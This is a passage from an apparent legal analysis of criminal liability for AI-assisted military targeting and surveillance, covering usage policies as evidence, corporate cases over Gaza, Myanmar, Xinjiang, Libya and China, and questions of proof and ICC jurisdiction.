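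| Keeps renting out cloud storage after seeing convincing evidence of the crimes | Guilty if the storage made a substantial difference | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty |
| Keeps updating the targeting tool after seeing the same evidence, because the contract is profitable | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| Retunes the tool to find more shelters, at the officers' request and knowing why they want it | Guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |
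| Updates the tool so that it excludes shelters | Not guilty, if the update only reduces the harm | Not guilty | Not guilty |

An engineer who stays on a project after learning of a military unit's abuses may save lives by adding shelters to a no-strike list, although activists often argue that a company must leave as soon as it learns of such abuses. She risks criminal liability if the same update also speeds up the unit's other attacks, because good intentions do not excuse knowing assistance under customary law. At the ICC, those intentions would be a strong defense against the claim that she acted with the purpose of facilitating the crimes.

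### Usage policies as evidence

Many AI companies publish rules on what customers may do with their models, and prosecutors could use those rules as evidence. *Code of War* (Bechrakis, 2026) describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude was reportedly part of Maven. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", but a federal judge blocked that designation on 26 March 2026. In 2024, OpenAI replaced its general ban on military uses with rules that permitted some defence work but prohibited developing or using weapons. It later clarified that customers should not use its models to directly facilitate lethal targeting.

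A ban shows that a company had considered a danger, which makes it harder for executives to claim otherwise, but it doesn't show that they knew a customer was committing crimes. Anthropic's two limits would not by themselves have prevented Claude from recommending targets for officers to approve. The limits are therefore weak evidence of what anyone at the company knew about the strikes in Iran, and insofar as they bear on purpose, they help the defence.

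Bechrakis is concerned that outsiders cannot check whether such safeguards work or whether a company has overridden them. A criminal court could order the company to produce some of the records outsiders lack. The most useful would show what the company did when its rules conflicted with what a valuable customer wanted, for instance whether it granted an exception, ignored an alert from its own monitoring, or reassigned an engineer who had complained. An employee's written warning about a particular unit would be stronger evidence than any published policy. Relaxing a policy proves little by itself, since working for an army is lawful.

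Staff who work beside soldiers can also provide evidence of what the company knew. They may see how long officers spend on each target and hear what the officers say about it, so the company can hardly claim it was too far away to know. A company might try to avoid liability by keeping its staff out of the room and switching off its monitoring. This would often work under the knowledge standard, unless the court applied the doctrine of wilful blindness and prosecutors could prove that someone at the company had already suspected the truth.

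### The companies named over Gaza

The most prominent accusation against technology suppliers came from Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories. Her 2025 report to the Human Rights Council, *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide*, named dozens of companies, including technology firms, arms makers, banks and builders. It said that Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, gave Israel's government broad access to their cloud and AI technology, and it urged the ICC and national courts to investigate both companies and their executives. Israel rejected the report as legally groundless.

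Albanese's case against Palantir goes furthest towards proving a state of mind. She found reasonable grounds to believe that the company had supplied its AI platform, which combines battlefield data for automated decision-making. In January 2024, Palantir announced a partnership with Israel's defence ministry and held a board meeting in Tel Aviv. In April 2025, a protester accused its chief executive, Alex Karp, of helping to kill Palestinians, and he answered, "Mostly terrorists, that's true." Albanese treated these events as signs of knowledge and purpose at the top of the company.

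They are much weaker evidence than the bookkeeper's testimony against Tesch. The meeting shows that Palantir's directors supported Israel in the war, but not that they wanted its forces to attack civilians. Karp's callous remark suggests he believed most of the dead were lawful targets. The word "mostly" might show that he knew civilians were dying too, but civilians can die in lawful strikes. Palantir has said it had no relationship with the Lavender and Gospel programmes, though it acknowledges supporting other Israeli defence work. If that is true, a prosecutor would first have to find out what its software did in Gaza.

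Google has said that its Nimbus contract is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that before the company signed in 2021, its staff had warned that the services could be linked to human rights violations, including in the West Bank. That warning would help prove that Google was aware of a risk. But it came more than two years before the war in Gaza, so it cannot prove that Google knew of any strike there. It also concerned only a risk of some violation, while the Blaškić judgment requires awareness that a crime is probable.

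Microsoft's account changed during 2025. In May it said that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August The Guardian and its partners reported that the military's Unit 8200 was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Some sources in the unit said officers had used the calls to prepare air strikes. On 25 September Microsoft said it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some of the cloud and AI services used by a unit in Israel's defence ministry. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data.

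Microsoft's decision to switch off particular services is some evidence in its executives' favor, because people who want to assist a crime don't usually cut off the supply when they learn of it. It does not settle what anyone knew before August, and it would not undo a substantial contribution to an earlier crime. Microsoft needed only about seven weeks and its own records to identify a problem and act, so executives at other cloud companies who receive similarly detailed reports will find it harder to say they could not check or stop anything.

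## When AI used for surveillance or social media contributes to persecution

Governments also use software to spread hatred of a minority or to find members of it they want to detain, and both can happen in peacetime. Coco gives an example of each. In Scenario 3, a software engineer at a state intelligence agency builds a social media algorithm that favours posts inciting violence against an ethnic minority. He knows this will worsen persecution, and riots and coordinated attacks follow. In Scenario 4, an intelligence officer oversees a surveillance tool that flags people by ethnicity and religion. The officer recognises that the tool is biased and open to misuse but justifies it on grounds of national security. The government later uses the tool's output to round up members of the targeted group.

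### Persecution, and why the final crime is easier to find

The most likely charge in both scenarios is persecution, a crime against humanity. Article 7 of the Rome Statute defines it as the "intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights" of a group because of its identity. The persecution must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and the accused must know of that attack. A campaign of mass arrests in peacetime can qualify as such an attack.

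The ICC also requires persecution to be connected to another crime, such as murder, torture or unlawful imprisonment, so a government that only watched a minority might avoid the charge. The arbitrary mass detention in Scenario 4 would meet this requirement.

These cases are easier than air strikes in one respect. If everyone involved in a strike makes an honest mistake, there may be no crime for an engineer to have assisted. In Coco's two scenarios, however, people beat or arrest others, usually knowing whom they have chosen and why. Coco makes this point about Scenario 4, where the officer is a step removed but human beings fully carry out the crimes.

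The software's accuracy also matters less here than in military targeting. An army may lawfully bomb enemy fighters whom its software has correctly identified, but police who use software to identify everyone who prays at home have an unlawful purpose, even if the software makes no mistakes.

A constable who sincerely but mistakenly believes that a flagged man is a terrorist may lack the discriminatory intent that persecution requires. The officials who made prayer a ground for suspicion would find it much harder to claim that they lacked this intent.

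### The engineer who tunes the feed

Coco would consider charging the engineer in Scenario 3 with instigation, which means prompting someone else to commit a crime. As with aiding and abetting, somebody else must commit a crime, though the engineer need not have any connection with the rioters. The instigation must also contribute substantially to that crime, meaning that it influenced the perpetrator's decision. If a rioter had fully made up his mind before he opened the app, the engineer did not instigate his crime.

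Suppose the new algorithm raises the number of people who see a typical call for violence from 2,000 to 60,000, and a mob burns down a neighbourhood the next day. Prosecutors could use the platform's logs to prove the increase, and perhaps that some of the rioters saw the posts, but not that the posts changed anyone's mind. Coco thinks circumstantial evidence can be enough. In 2018 United Nations judges convicted the Serbian nationalist politician Vojislav Šešelj partly over a speech in the village of Hrtkovci. He had called for the village's Croats to leave, and a campaign of harassment then drove many of them out.

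To be liable, the engineer must also have known that his work would influence people to commit crimes, though he need not share their aims. The ICTY accepted that awareness of a substantial likelihood that a crime would follow was enough. Coco suggests that courts might look for proof in internal messages, design choices and patterns in the data.

A commercial engineer who promotes whatever holds users' attention is a harder case. If he learns that in one country he is mostly promoting calls to attack a minority, and changes nothing, he might be guilty under the ICTY's standard. But ICC judges might acquit him, because they have refused to treat awareness of a risk as intent.

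The Rome Statute makes it a separate offence to directly and publicly incite genocide. The offence is complete as soon as the words are published, so the prosecution does not have to prove that they influenced anyone. However, *Of Code and Consequence* notes that no other international crime has such an offence. An engineer who promotes calls to drive a minority out of its jobs and homes has neither instigated a crime nor incited genocide if nobody acts on those calls.

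The same article argues that the Statute, designed for a pre-digital era, deals poorly with platforms that put engagement ahead of accuracy, and considers amending it. The main obstacle is probably intent rather than technology. A feed that reaches millions of people is public enough for incitement, but incitement also requires an intent to bring about genocide. If an algorithm promotes a post calling for murder because people click on it, that is not evidence that anyone at the company had that intent.

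### The radio station and the newspaper

The nearest precedent is the Media case at the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, which concerned the role of the radio station RTLM and the newspaper *Kangura* in the 1994 genocide of the Tutsi. In 2003 the trial judges convicted three men of genocide and other crimes: Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of the station; Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, its second-in-command; and Hassan Ngeze, the newspaper's editor. The appeals judges reversed many of these findings in *Nahimana et al. v. The Prosecutor* (2007).

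They found that broadcasts before 6 April had stirred up ethnic hatred, but that the evidence did not prove these broadcasts contributed substantially to the killings. Broadcasts after 6 April did contribute substantially, and some directly incited genocide.

The judges overturned Nahimana's conviction for instigating genocide because no evidence showed that he had played an active part in the later broadcasts. They still held him responsible as a superior for incitement and persecution by the station's staff, because he could have stopped or punished them and did not. They reduced his sentence from life to 30 years.

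Barayagwiza controlled the journalists before 6 April, but the prosecution did not prove that he still did afterwards, when the broadcasts became criminal. He was therefore not guilty as a superior for any of the broadcasts. He was sentenced to 32 years for other acts, including supervising roadblocks where militiamen killed Tutsi.

Judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda upheld Ngeze's conviction for incitement over articles from 1994, but not the finding that his newspaper, *Kangura*, had instigated genocide. *Kangura* had helped create a climate of violence, and the judges accepted that there was "probably a link" to the genocide, but this did not prove beyond reasonable doubt that the articles of early 1994 had contributed substantially to killings between April and July. Prosecutors could face the same difficulty with a social media feed that spread hatred for years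 before an attack.

The court in Nahimana's case applied the usual test for superiors, and running a channel did not by itself make anyone guilty of what others said on it. The engineer's boss in Scenario 3 could be in Nahimana's position, because the engineer is a subordinate who knowingly helped bring about violence.

The tribunal also held that the hateful broadcasts after 6 April, which accompanied calls for genocide and were part of a violent campaign against the Tutsi, were themselves acts of persecution. The judges left open whether hate speech that does not incite violence could be grave enough to be persecution, and Judge Theodor Meron dissented from Nahimana's conviction for that crime. On the majority's reasoning, a prosecutor could try to charge Coco's engineer with committing persecution himself, but the tribunal did not have to decide whether selecting other people's words for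 an audience is equivalent to broadcasting one's own.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission said in 2018 that the country's top generals should be investigated for genocide. The mission also called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate in a country where most users regarded Facebook as the internet. It described the company's response as slow and ineffective.

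The investigators tested Facebook's response by reporting a post containing threats against a human rights defender four times. Each time, Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules. The investigators did not determine how far Facebook posts had led to violence, but they called for an independent examination of that question.

Facebook's executives could delete posts and change the ranking algorithm, but they did not command the users who wrote the posts. Nahimana's conviction depended on his power over the station's staff, so it is a poor precedent for convicting a platform's executives as superiors of its users. A prosecutor would instead need to show that the executives instigated or assisted a crime. Repeated complaints about particular posts could help prove knowledge, but the company's response to them would be weak evidence that anyone wanted violence, because a careless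 company with too few Burmese-speaking reviewers would have responded in the same way.

In November 2024, the ICC's prosecutor requested an arrest warrant for Myanmar's army commander, Min Aung Hlaing, but not for anyone at Facebook. The charges were deportation and persecution of the Rohingya.

Victims have instead sued the company, now called Meta, in the United States. A Rohingya refugee brought the case in 2021, and another later joined it. According to Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026), the plaintiffs alleged that Meta arranged for phone companies to preinstall Facebook and adjusted its algorithms to "boost" negative content and so increase engagement and advertising revenue. These claims concern the company's own choices as well as its users' posts.

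The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit against Meta on 28 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Facebook Spared From Suit Alleging It Spurred Myanmar Violence*, 2026). It relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The court held that this protection extends to algorithms that recommend posts, although its judges expressed concern about the law's reach (Daily Journal, *9th Circuit judges question scope of Section 230 protections*, 2026). The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June (Curley, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*, 2026).

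The ruling does not establish whether Facebook contributed to the violence. It also offers executives little protection from prosecution, because Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law or bind foreign or international courts.

### The policing platform in Xinjiang

Police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, where the authorities have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch obtained the system's mobile app and published an analysis of its code in 2019. The platform combined personal records with data from checkpoints, cameras and phones, and flagged people as suspicious for officers to investigate. People could be flagged for using too much electricity, avoiding the front door, or installing foreign messaging apps.

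Leaked government documents, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the same year, show that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for the detention camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of those flagged. Because officials did not treat all flagged people the same way, it would be hard for them to argue that the machine had made the decision.

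The figures are consistent with Scenario 4, but they do not prove what any particular developer knew. Coco thinks the intelligence officer in that scenario could be guilty of aiding persecution if the applicable law requires only knowledge, not the purpose of facilitating the crime. An officer who keeps improving the system after seeing the government fill camps with people the system listed has a much weaker defence than one who knew only that the government might misuse it. The same is true of a supplier who keeps updating a targeting tool.

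It is unclear how much of the platform counts as AI. Some of its cameras used facial recognition, but flagging a person for using too much electricity takes only a simple rule. The distinction matters little for criminal liability, since helping the police detain people for their religion is no less serious when the tool is a simple database.

In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that the detentions in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. China rejects the accusations. No court is known to have tried anyone for building or running the platform.

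### French surveillance equipment in Libya and Egypt

French prosecutors and judges have gone further against companies that sold surveillance technology abroad. Amesys supplied Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya with equipment for deep packet inspection, which reads internet traffic as it passes through a network. Nexa Technologies, the successor to the Amesys business, is accused of supplying surveillance technology to Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government in Egypt.

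The International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) and the French League for Human Rights filed the complaints behind both cases. FIDH says Amesys knew when it made the sales that Libya would use the equipment against the opposition. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *French executives of Amesys and Nexa Technologies face torture charges*, the company has said that it made the deal while France and other Western countries were seeking better relations with Gaddafi, who visited Paris in 2007. That may explain why the sale seemed acceptable, but it does not rebut the claim that the company knew whom Libya would spy on.

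In June 2021 investigating judges in Paris charged four executives of the two companies with complicity in torture in the Libyan case, and with complicity in torture and enforced disappearance in the Egyptian one. They also charged Amesys itself, which is possible because French criminal law, unlike the Rome Statute, applies to companies. On 21 November 2022 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the charges against Amesys and its executives but cancelled those against two employees, according to the centre's *Amesys lawsuit (re Libya)*. In France such charges mean that judges have found serious or consistent evidence, not that anyone is guilty.

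The reported accusations concern interception equipment rather than AI, but a profiling tool would raise the same question about its link to the crime. To convict, a French court would have to find that the equipment helped the security services torture people, for instance by identifying them or by giving interrogators their messages. It would probably not need proof that the executives wanted the torture to happen. In a 2021 ruling on the cement company Lafarge's payments to armed groups in Syria, France's highest court held that knowingly facilitating crimes against humanity can be enough for complicity.

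### Cisco and the Falun Gong

Members of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement that the government banned in 1999, sued the American technology company Cisco and two of its executives in 2011. The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco helped design the "Golden Shield", a national surveillance system, and that the authorities used it to find Falun Gong members whom they then detained and tortured.

The courts assumed that the allegations were true because they were deciding whether the case could proceed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor summarised the allegations in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). Cisco engineers in California allegedly built tools that analysed internet activity to identify individual believers. Interrogators allegedly used information about prisoners' families to threaten the prisoners into renouncing their beliefs. Cisco allegedly later created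 a video surveillance system that, combined with facial recognition, became a main way of identifying believers at protests and religious gatherings.

The alleged evidence of Cisco's state of mind is unusually strong. Internal files reportedly described Falun Gong members as "viruses", and Cisco allegedly promised in its marketing in China to adapt the system to the campaign against them. A court that believed this evidence could find that those responsible meant to facilitate persecution, which might satisfy even the ICC's purpose test. Cisco has denied customising its products for repression.

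No American court will now test those allegations under the law the plaintiffs relied on. The Supreme Court ruled six to three on 23 June 2026 that courts may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims over violations of international law. It also held, eight to one, that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover people who merely aid torturers. The judgment reversed the appeals court decision that had allowed the case to continue.

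The majority did not decide whether Cisco had helped China commit crimes, and its ruling does not change the international rules on complicity. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the political branches or "other international actors" might provide redress. But victims have lost an important way to put pressure on companies, since earlier suits under the statute had produced some settlements worth millions of dollars.

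The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (2026) describes an Associated Press investigation that found American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state. That finding covers many products and years of sales, but a criminal court would need to connect one person's work to particular arrests or acts of torture, as the Falun Gong plaintiffs tried to do.

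| Case | Kind of proceeding | Part played by AI | Status or latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media case, Rwanda | Criminal | None | Final appeal judgment in November 2007 |
| Rohingya suit against Meta | Civil | Algorithms that ranked and recommended posts | Dismissal upheld in April 2026; Meta opposed a rehearing in June |
| Policing platform in Xinjiang | No known trial | Facial recognition, alongside simple rules | UN human rights office reported possible crimes against humanity in 2022 |
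| Amesys, sales to Libya | Criminal | None reported | Charges against the company and its executives upheld in November 2022 |
| Nexa, sales to Egypt | Criminal | None reported | Executives charged in June 2021 |
| Falun Gong suit against Cisco | Civil | Facial recognition in a later video system | Supreme Court ruled for Cisco in June 2026 |

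## Whether a case could be proved, and which court could hear it

Much of what the public knows about Lavender, the Xinjiang policing platform and Cisco's work in China comes from anonymous officers, leaked documents and internal company files. Such sources may be enough for a newspaper or a United Nations inquiry, but a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt of what a particular person knew at a particular time. It also needs jurisdiction, meaning legal power over that person and that crime. A prosecution can fail on either point even if the prosecutor wins every argument about intent and command responsibility.

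### The records a prosecutor would need

Targeting software can record a great deal about how people use it. The table lists the records that would matter most after a strike like the one on the shelter.

| Record | What it could help prove | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation log | When the software proposed the building, and from which data | The military unit |
| Confidence score and cut-off | How sure the system appeared to be, and who set or lowered the threshold | The military unit |
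| Review times | Whether the analyst examined the evidence or merely clicked through it | The military unit |
| Test reports | What error rate the people who bought or approved the system knew about | The supplier, military testers and procurement officials |
| Alerts shown to the operator | That a particular person saw a warning and overrode it | The military unit |
| Model version and settings | Which software produced the output, and who had changed it | The supplier and the military's technical staff |
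| Messages | What people believed and wanted | Military networks, company servers and private phones |

Alerts and messages are the best evidence of knowledge, while most of the other records prove only that someone ran a risk. If the analyst's screen showed a probable match between the building and the shelter register, and he approved it as a target nine seconds later, he could hardly claim he never considered that it might be a shelter.

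Even a precise record can be ambiguous. A 20-second review might show carelessness, or it might mean that the officer had studied the same building the day before. Several people may share one login. A score of 90 may not mean a 90 percent chance of being right, so the prosecutor would have to find out what officers were told it meant. Test reports have a similar limit. Greipl points out that reliability under stated conditions is not the same as predictability in a new situation.

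The supplier may also be unable to tell a prosecutor how its software was used. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know whether or how the American military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

### Whether software leaves better evidence than people do

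Defenders of AI targeting can argue that it makes crimes easier to prove. Before such software existed, an officer's reasons for choosing a target might survive only in memory, which is unreliable, as the pilots who recalled imaginary signs of an engine fire showed. A log written at the time is better evidence. Unlike an officer's judgment, the software can also be rerun with one fact changed, so investigators can, for example, replace an old photograph with a recent one and see whether the software still flags the building.

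To rerun the system, investigators need the exact model, its settings and the data as they stood on the day, and armies constantly update their databases. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so investigators would also need the original answer. Rerunning the system would show what affected its output. To show why an officer accepted that output, the prosecutor would still depend on the officer's own words and actions, and the model's opacity makes little difference to that question.

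Secrecy is the larger obstacle, because the organisation under suspicion usually holds the logs. When Senator Mark Kelly asked whether AI was helping with targeting decisions, Major General Steven Marks would not describe the LUCAS drone system in any depth at an open hearing and offered a classified briefing, according to Capitol Releases. Even lawmakers with security clearances may learn little, to judge from NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Facts sometimes come out through unrelated litigation. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer filed a sworn declaration in a lawsuit against xAI. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the officer stated that a government version of the company's chatbot, Grok, had contributed to work in Maven that sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within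 96 hours".

The Rome Statute allows even member states to withhold information that would harm their national security. This can also deprive the defence of evidence it needs. An analyst accused of ignoring a warning may need the log to show that the warning never reached his screen. In 2008 ICC judges halted the trial of Thomas Lubanga for months because prosecutors had obtained more than 200 documents under promises of confidentiality and could not show them to him, although some might have helped his case. Logs make proof easier only if somebody preserves them and both sides can use them.

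### Gotovina and the 200-metre standard

Without such records, prosecutors have to infer intent from the results of an attack. The leading case on the limits of such inferences concerns Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general. In August 1995 his forces shelled Knin and three other towns as Croatia retook the Krajina region from rebel Serbs, and most of the region's Serbs fled.

In April 2011 the ICTY sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison for crimes that included taking part in a joint criminal enterprise to drive the Serbs out. The trial judges had evidence of a planning meeting and an order to put the towns under artillery fire, but the order could have referred to military targets inside the towns. To decide what the gunners had aimed at, the judges looked at where the shells fell. They accepted that a shell landing within 200 metres of a military target might have been aimed at it, and treated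 those landing farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack on the town. By a common estimate, only about 5 percent of the 900 or more shells fired at Knin fell outside that distance.

On 16 November 2012 the appeals judges acquitted Gotovina by three votes to two. They found that no evidence supported the 200-metre standard and that the trial judges had not explained it. The trial judges had heard that wind, temperature and range all affect accuracy, yet they applied one margin to different weapons at different distances. The majority held that without the standard, it could not rule out that the craters came from, for example, misses or shots at moving military vehicles. It considered the remaining evidence too weak to prove an unlawful attack, and therefore also reversed the finding of a joint criminal enterprise.

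Judges Carmel Agius and Fausto Pocar dissented, arguing that the majority had considered each piece of evidence in isolation and had not asked whether the shelling was unlawful under a better standard. Their criticism is persuasive, since the majority never said what margin would have been right. But the majority was surely correct that a court can't convict someone on the basis of a margin that nobody can justify.

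The same problem would arise with patterns of error in AI targeting. Suppose a unit carries out 200 strikes with software that was wrong one time in ten in tests, and 60 of the strikes hit civilian homes. At the tested error rate, one would expect about 20. If the errors are independent, chance alone could not plausibly explain the difference. But that wouldn't prove that anybody wanted to hit homes, because the testers may have tested the software on a different kind of city or with more recent data. The prosecutor would need an expert to establish how often the system errs when people use it honestly in that place.

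Other patterns would be harder to explain innocently. An officer might demand high scores before approving buildings as targets in one district but accept low scores in a district where a minority lives. He might quickly reject mistaken recommendations that concerned his own side's property but never those that concerned the enemy's.

Targeting software would give prosecutors one advantage they lacked in Gotovina's case. The judges had to work out from craters what the gunners had been aiming at. A targeting log would normally show which building the officers chose, so the trial could focus on why they chose it.

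### Three mistaken strikes and no convictions

On 4 September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein, a German commander at Kunduz in Afghanistan, ordered American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. The tankers were stuck on a sandbank in a river, and villagers had come to collect fuel. The pilots offered to fly low over the crowd first, but Klein turned them down. Estimates of the dead range from dozens to more than a hundred.

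German federal prosecutors closed their criminal investigation in April 2010. They concluded that Klein was convinced only insurgents were at the site, because an informant had repeatedly said so. Under Germany's code of international crimes, a disproportionate attack is a crime only if the attacker is certain it will cause excessive harm. The prosecutors also ruled out murder under ordinary German law because they considered the bombing lawful under humanitarian law, given what Klein knew.

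Abdul Hanan, an Afghan father who lost two sons, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the investigation had been inadequate. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the court held that Germany had a duty to investigate even though the deaths occurred in Afghanistan, and found unanimously that it had fulfilled that duty. The judges gave weight to radio recordings and infrared images from the aircraft, which nobody could have altered afterwards and which helped to clear Klein by supporting his account.

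The American attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015 led to discipline but no charges. When General Joseph Votel presented the findings in April 2016, he attributed the attack to human error made worse by failures of procedure and equipment, and said that the term "war crime" usually applies to intentional acts. The crew had sent the building's coordinates to headquarters about a minute before firing. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but nobody at headquarters noticed the match. Software could have checked the coordinates against the list almost instantly and raised an alert, and a record of that alert could have been used to identify anyone who ignored it.

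The third strike was in Kabul on 29 August 2021. According to Just Security, it killed an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The military had mistaken him for an Islamic State bomber. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, called the strike an "honest mistake" and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. Video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, but he said this was easy to miss in real time.

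Investigators in all three cases had recordings and could question the people involved, so lack of evidence does not explain these outcomes. The requirement of intent or knowledge decided the German case and was among the reasons the Americans gave. The main barrier to prosecuting honest mistakes is therefore the law. Evidence matters most when someone falsely claims to have made a mistake. Who examines the evidence also matters. A civilian prosecutor reviewed Klein's decision and an international court reviewed the prosecutor's decision, while the American military investigated itself in the other two cases.

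### When the ICC has jurisdiction

Without a referral from the UN Security Council, the ICC can normally try someone only if the crime took place on a member state's territory or the accused is a member state's national. Palestine has been a member since 2015 and Afghanistan since 2003.

| Strikes | Is the state where they landed a member? | Is the attackers' state a member? | ICC jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
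| Gaza | Palestine: yes | Israel: no | Yes, according to a 2021 ruling that Israel disputes |
| Minab | Iran: no | United States: no | None at present |
| Kunduz, 2009 | Afghanistan: yes | Germany: yes; United States: no | Yes |
| Kunduz hospital and Kabul | Afghanistan: yes | United States: no | Yes |

Iran could bring the Minab strike before the court by formally accepting its jurisdiction, which a state can do for past events. But that would also allow the prosecutor to investigate crimes by Iranian officials, which gives Iran a strong reason not to. The Security Council could also refer the case, but the United States could veto the referral.

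The ICC can try a citizen of a member state even when it cannot try the others involved in the crime. If a British contractor had knowingly helped American forces commit a crime in Iran, the court could try the contractor, because Britain is a member, but not the American officers. Judges have also held that the court has jurisdiction if part of a crime occurs on a member's territory. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) applies this to computers, concluding that someone who attacks a hospital's systems from another country commits the crime in both countries, just as someone who fires a missile across a border does. The Office does not expect to claim jurisdiction merely because data passed through a member state's cables.

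The draft also says that the court can try an accomplice to a crime committed on a member's territory, even if the accomplice was elsewhere at the time. On that view, an engineer in California could face charges over a strike in Gaza. The judges have not yet ruled on this.

Even when the ICC has jurisdiction, its prosecutor does not have to bring a case. The court authorised an investigation in Afghanistan in 2020 that could cover American forces, but in 2021 the prosecutor decided to concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State. A case must also be grave enough. In 2014 the prosecutor declined to investigate an Israeli raid on an aid flotilla, in which ten people died, because it did not meet that requirement.

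### National courts go first

Under the rule of complementarity, the ICC must leave a case to a state that is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. The judges ask whether the state is pursuing the same person for substantially the same conduct. A criminal investigation like Germany's into Klein would normally meet that test. An inquiry that examines faulty procedures but never considers anyone's criminal guilt might not.

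For strikes outside the ICC's reach, such as the one at Minab, the attacker's own courts are the most obvious alternative. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* considers American military law more promising than the law of war crimes. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes dereliction of duty, even when it is negligent. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, but would not have to prove an intent to hit civilians.

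That seems a realistic way to prosecute an officer who skipped a required check, although dereliction is a much less serious offence than a war crime. The article applies only to people in uniform, so it would not cover a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency or a contractor's engineer. Its use also depends on the military's willingness to prosecute its own members. According to the same analysis, the federal War Crimes Act excludes collateral damage and lets the defence secretary give the Justice Department a view on possible prosecutions.

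Other countries can use universal jurisdiction, the power to try certain crimes regardless of where they took place or who committed them. In 2022 a German court sentenced Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence officer, to life in prison for crimes against humanity in Damascus. Intent in ordinary German criminal law includes dolus eventualis, and Germany's code of international crimes generally uses the same definition of intent unless a particular crime requires more. An officer who knowingly accepted the risk that a flagged house was a family's home might therefore be guilty in Germany of attacking civilians, even if the ICC would acquit him.

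Universal jurisdiction has a poor record against suspects whose governments protect them. Germany could try Raslan because he was living there as a refugee. In January 2025 a Brazilian judge ordered police to investigate an Israeli soldier, who was on holiday in Brazil, over the destruction of homes in Gaza. The soldier promptly left the country. German prosecutors can decline a case if the suspect is not in Germany and is not expected there. Serving prime ministers and foreign ministers are immune in foreign national courts.

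But national prosecutors have experience with digital evidence. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* cites cases in Finland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Germany in which prosecutors used images from smartphones and social media against fighters who had posed with mutilated bodies in Iraq or Syria. A classified targeting log is much harder to obtain than a photograph the suspect posted himself, but national police can at least search a company's offices in their own country.

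### Sanctions on the court

The ICC has no police force and depends on states to arrest suspects and hand over evidence. A 2002 American law already barred most cooperation with the court. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on people involved in its investigations of Americans or of American allies such as Israel. By the end of that year, the United States had sanctioned eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors, including Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor.

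Sanctions freeze a person's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to provide services to that person without permission. This is a serious problem for cases about military AI, because American companies built much of the software and may hold test reports and messages about it. A company might fear that answering a sanctioned prosecutor's questions would break American law. In January 2024 the prosecutor's office partnered with Microsoft on a conference about cyber-enabled crimes, but by late 2025 the court was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with a German-made alternative.

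### The ICC prosecutor's policy on AI

The prosecutor's office published its final policy on cyber-enabled crimes on 3 December 2025. Its definition of "cyber" includes AI. The draft of March 2025 said that a crime may involve software working as its makers intended, such as a program that assigns and authorises targets automatically. The draft was cautious about AI systems whose effects nobody intended or foresaw. It said these cases must follow the same principles as any other, including the need for a guilty mind and the rules on mistakes.

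Those principles do not settle the dispute over intent. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) says the final version recognises a need to understand how autonomous systems affect responsibility. According to an article published by the NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore, AI decision-support systems are already in use in situations under ICC investigation, and prosecutors need techniques for investigating these systems.

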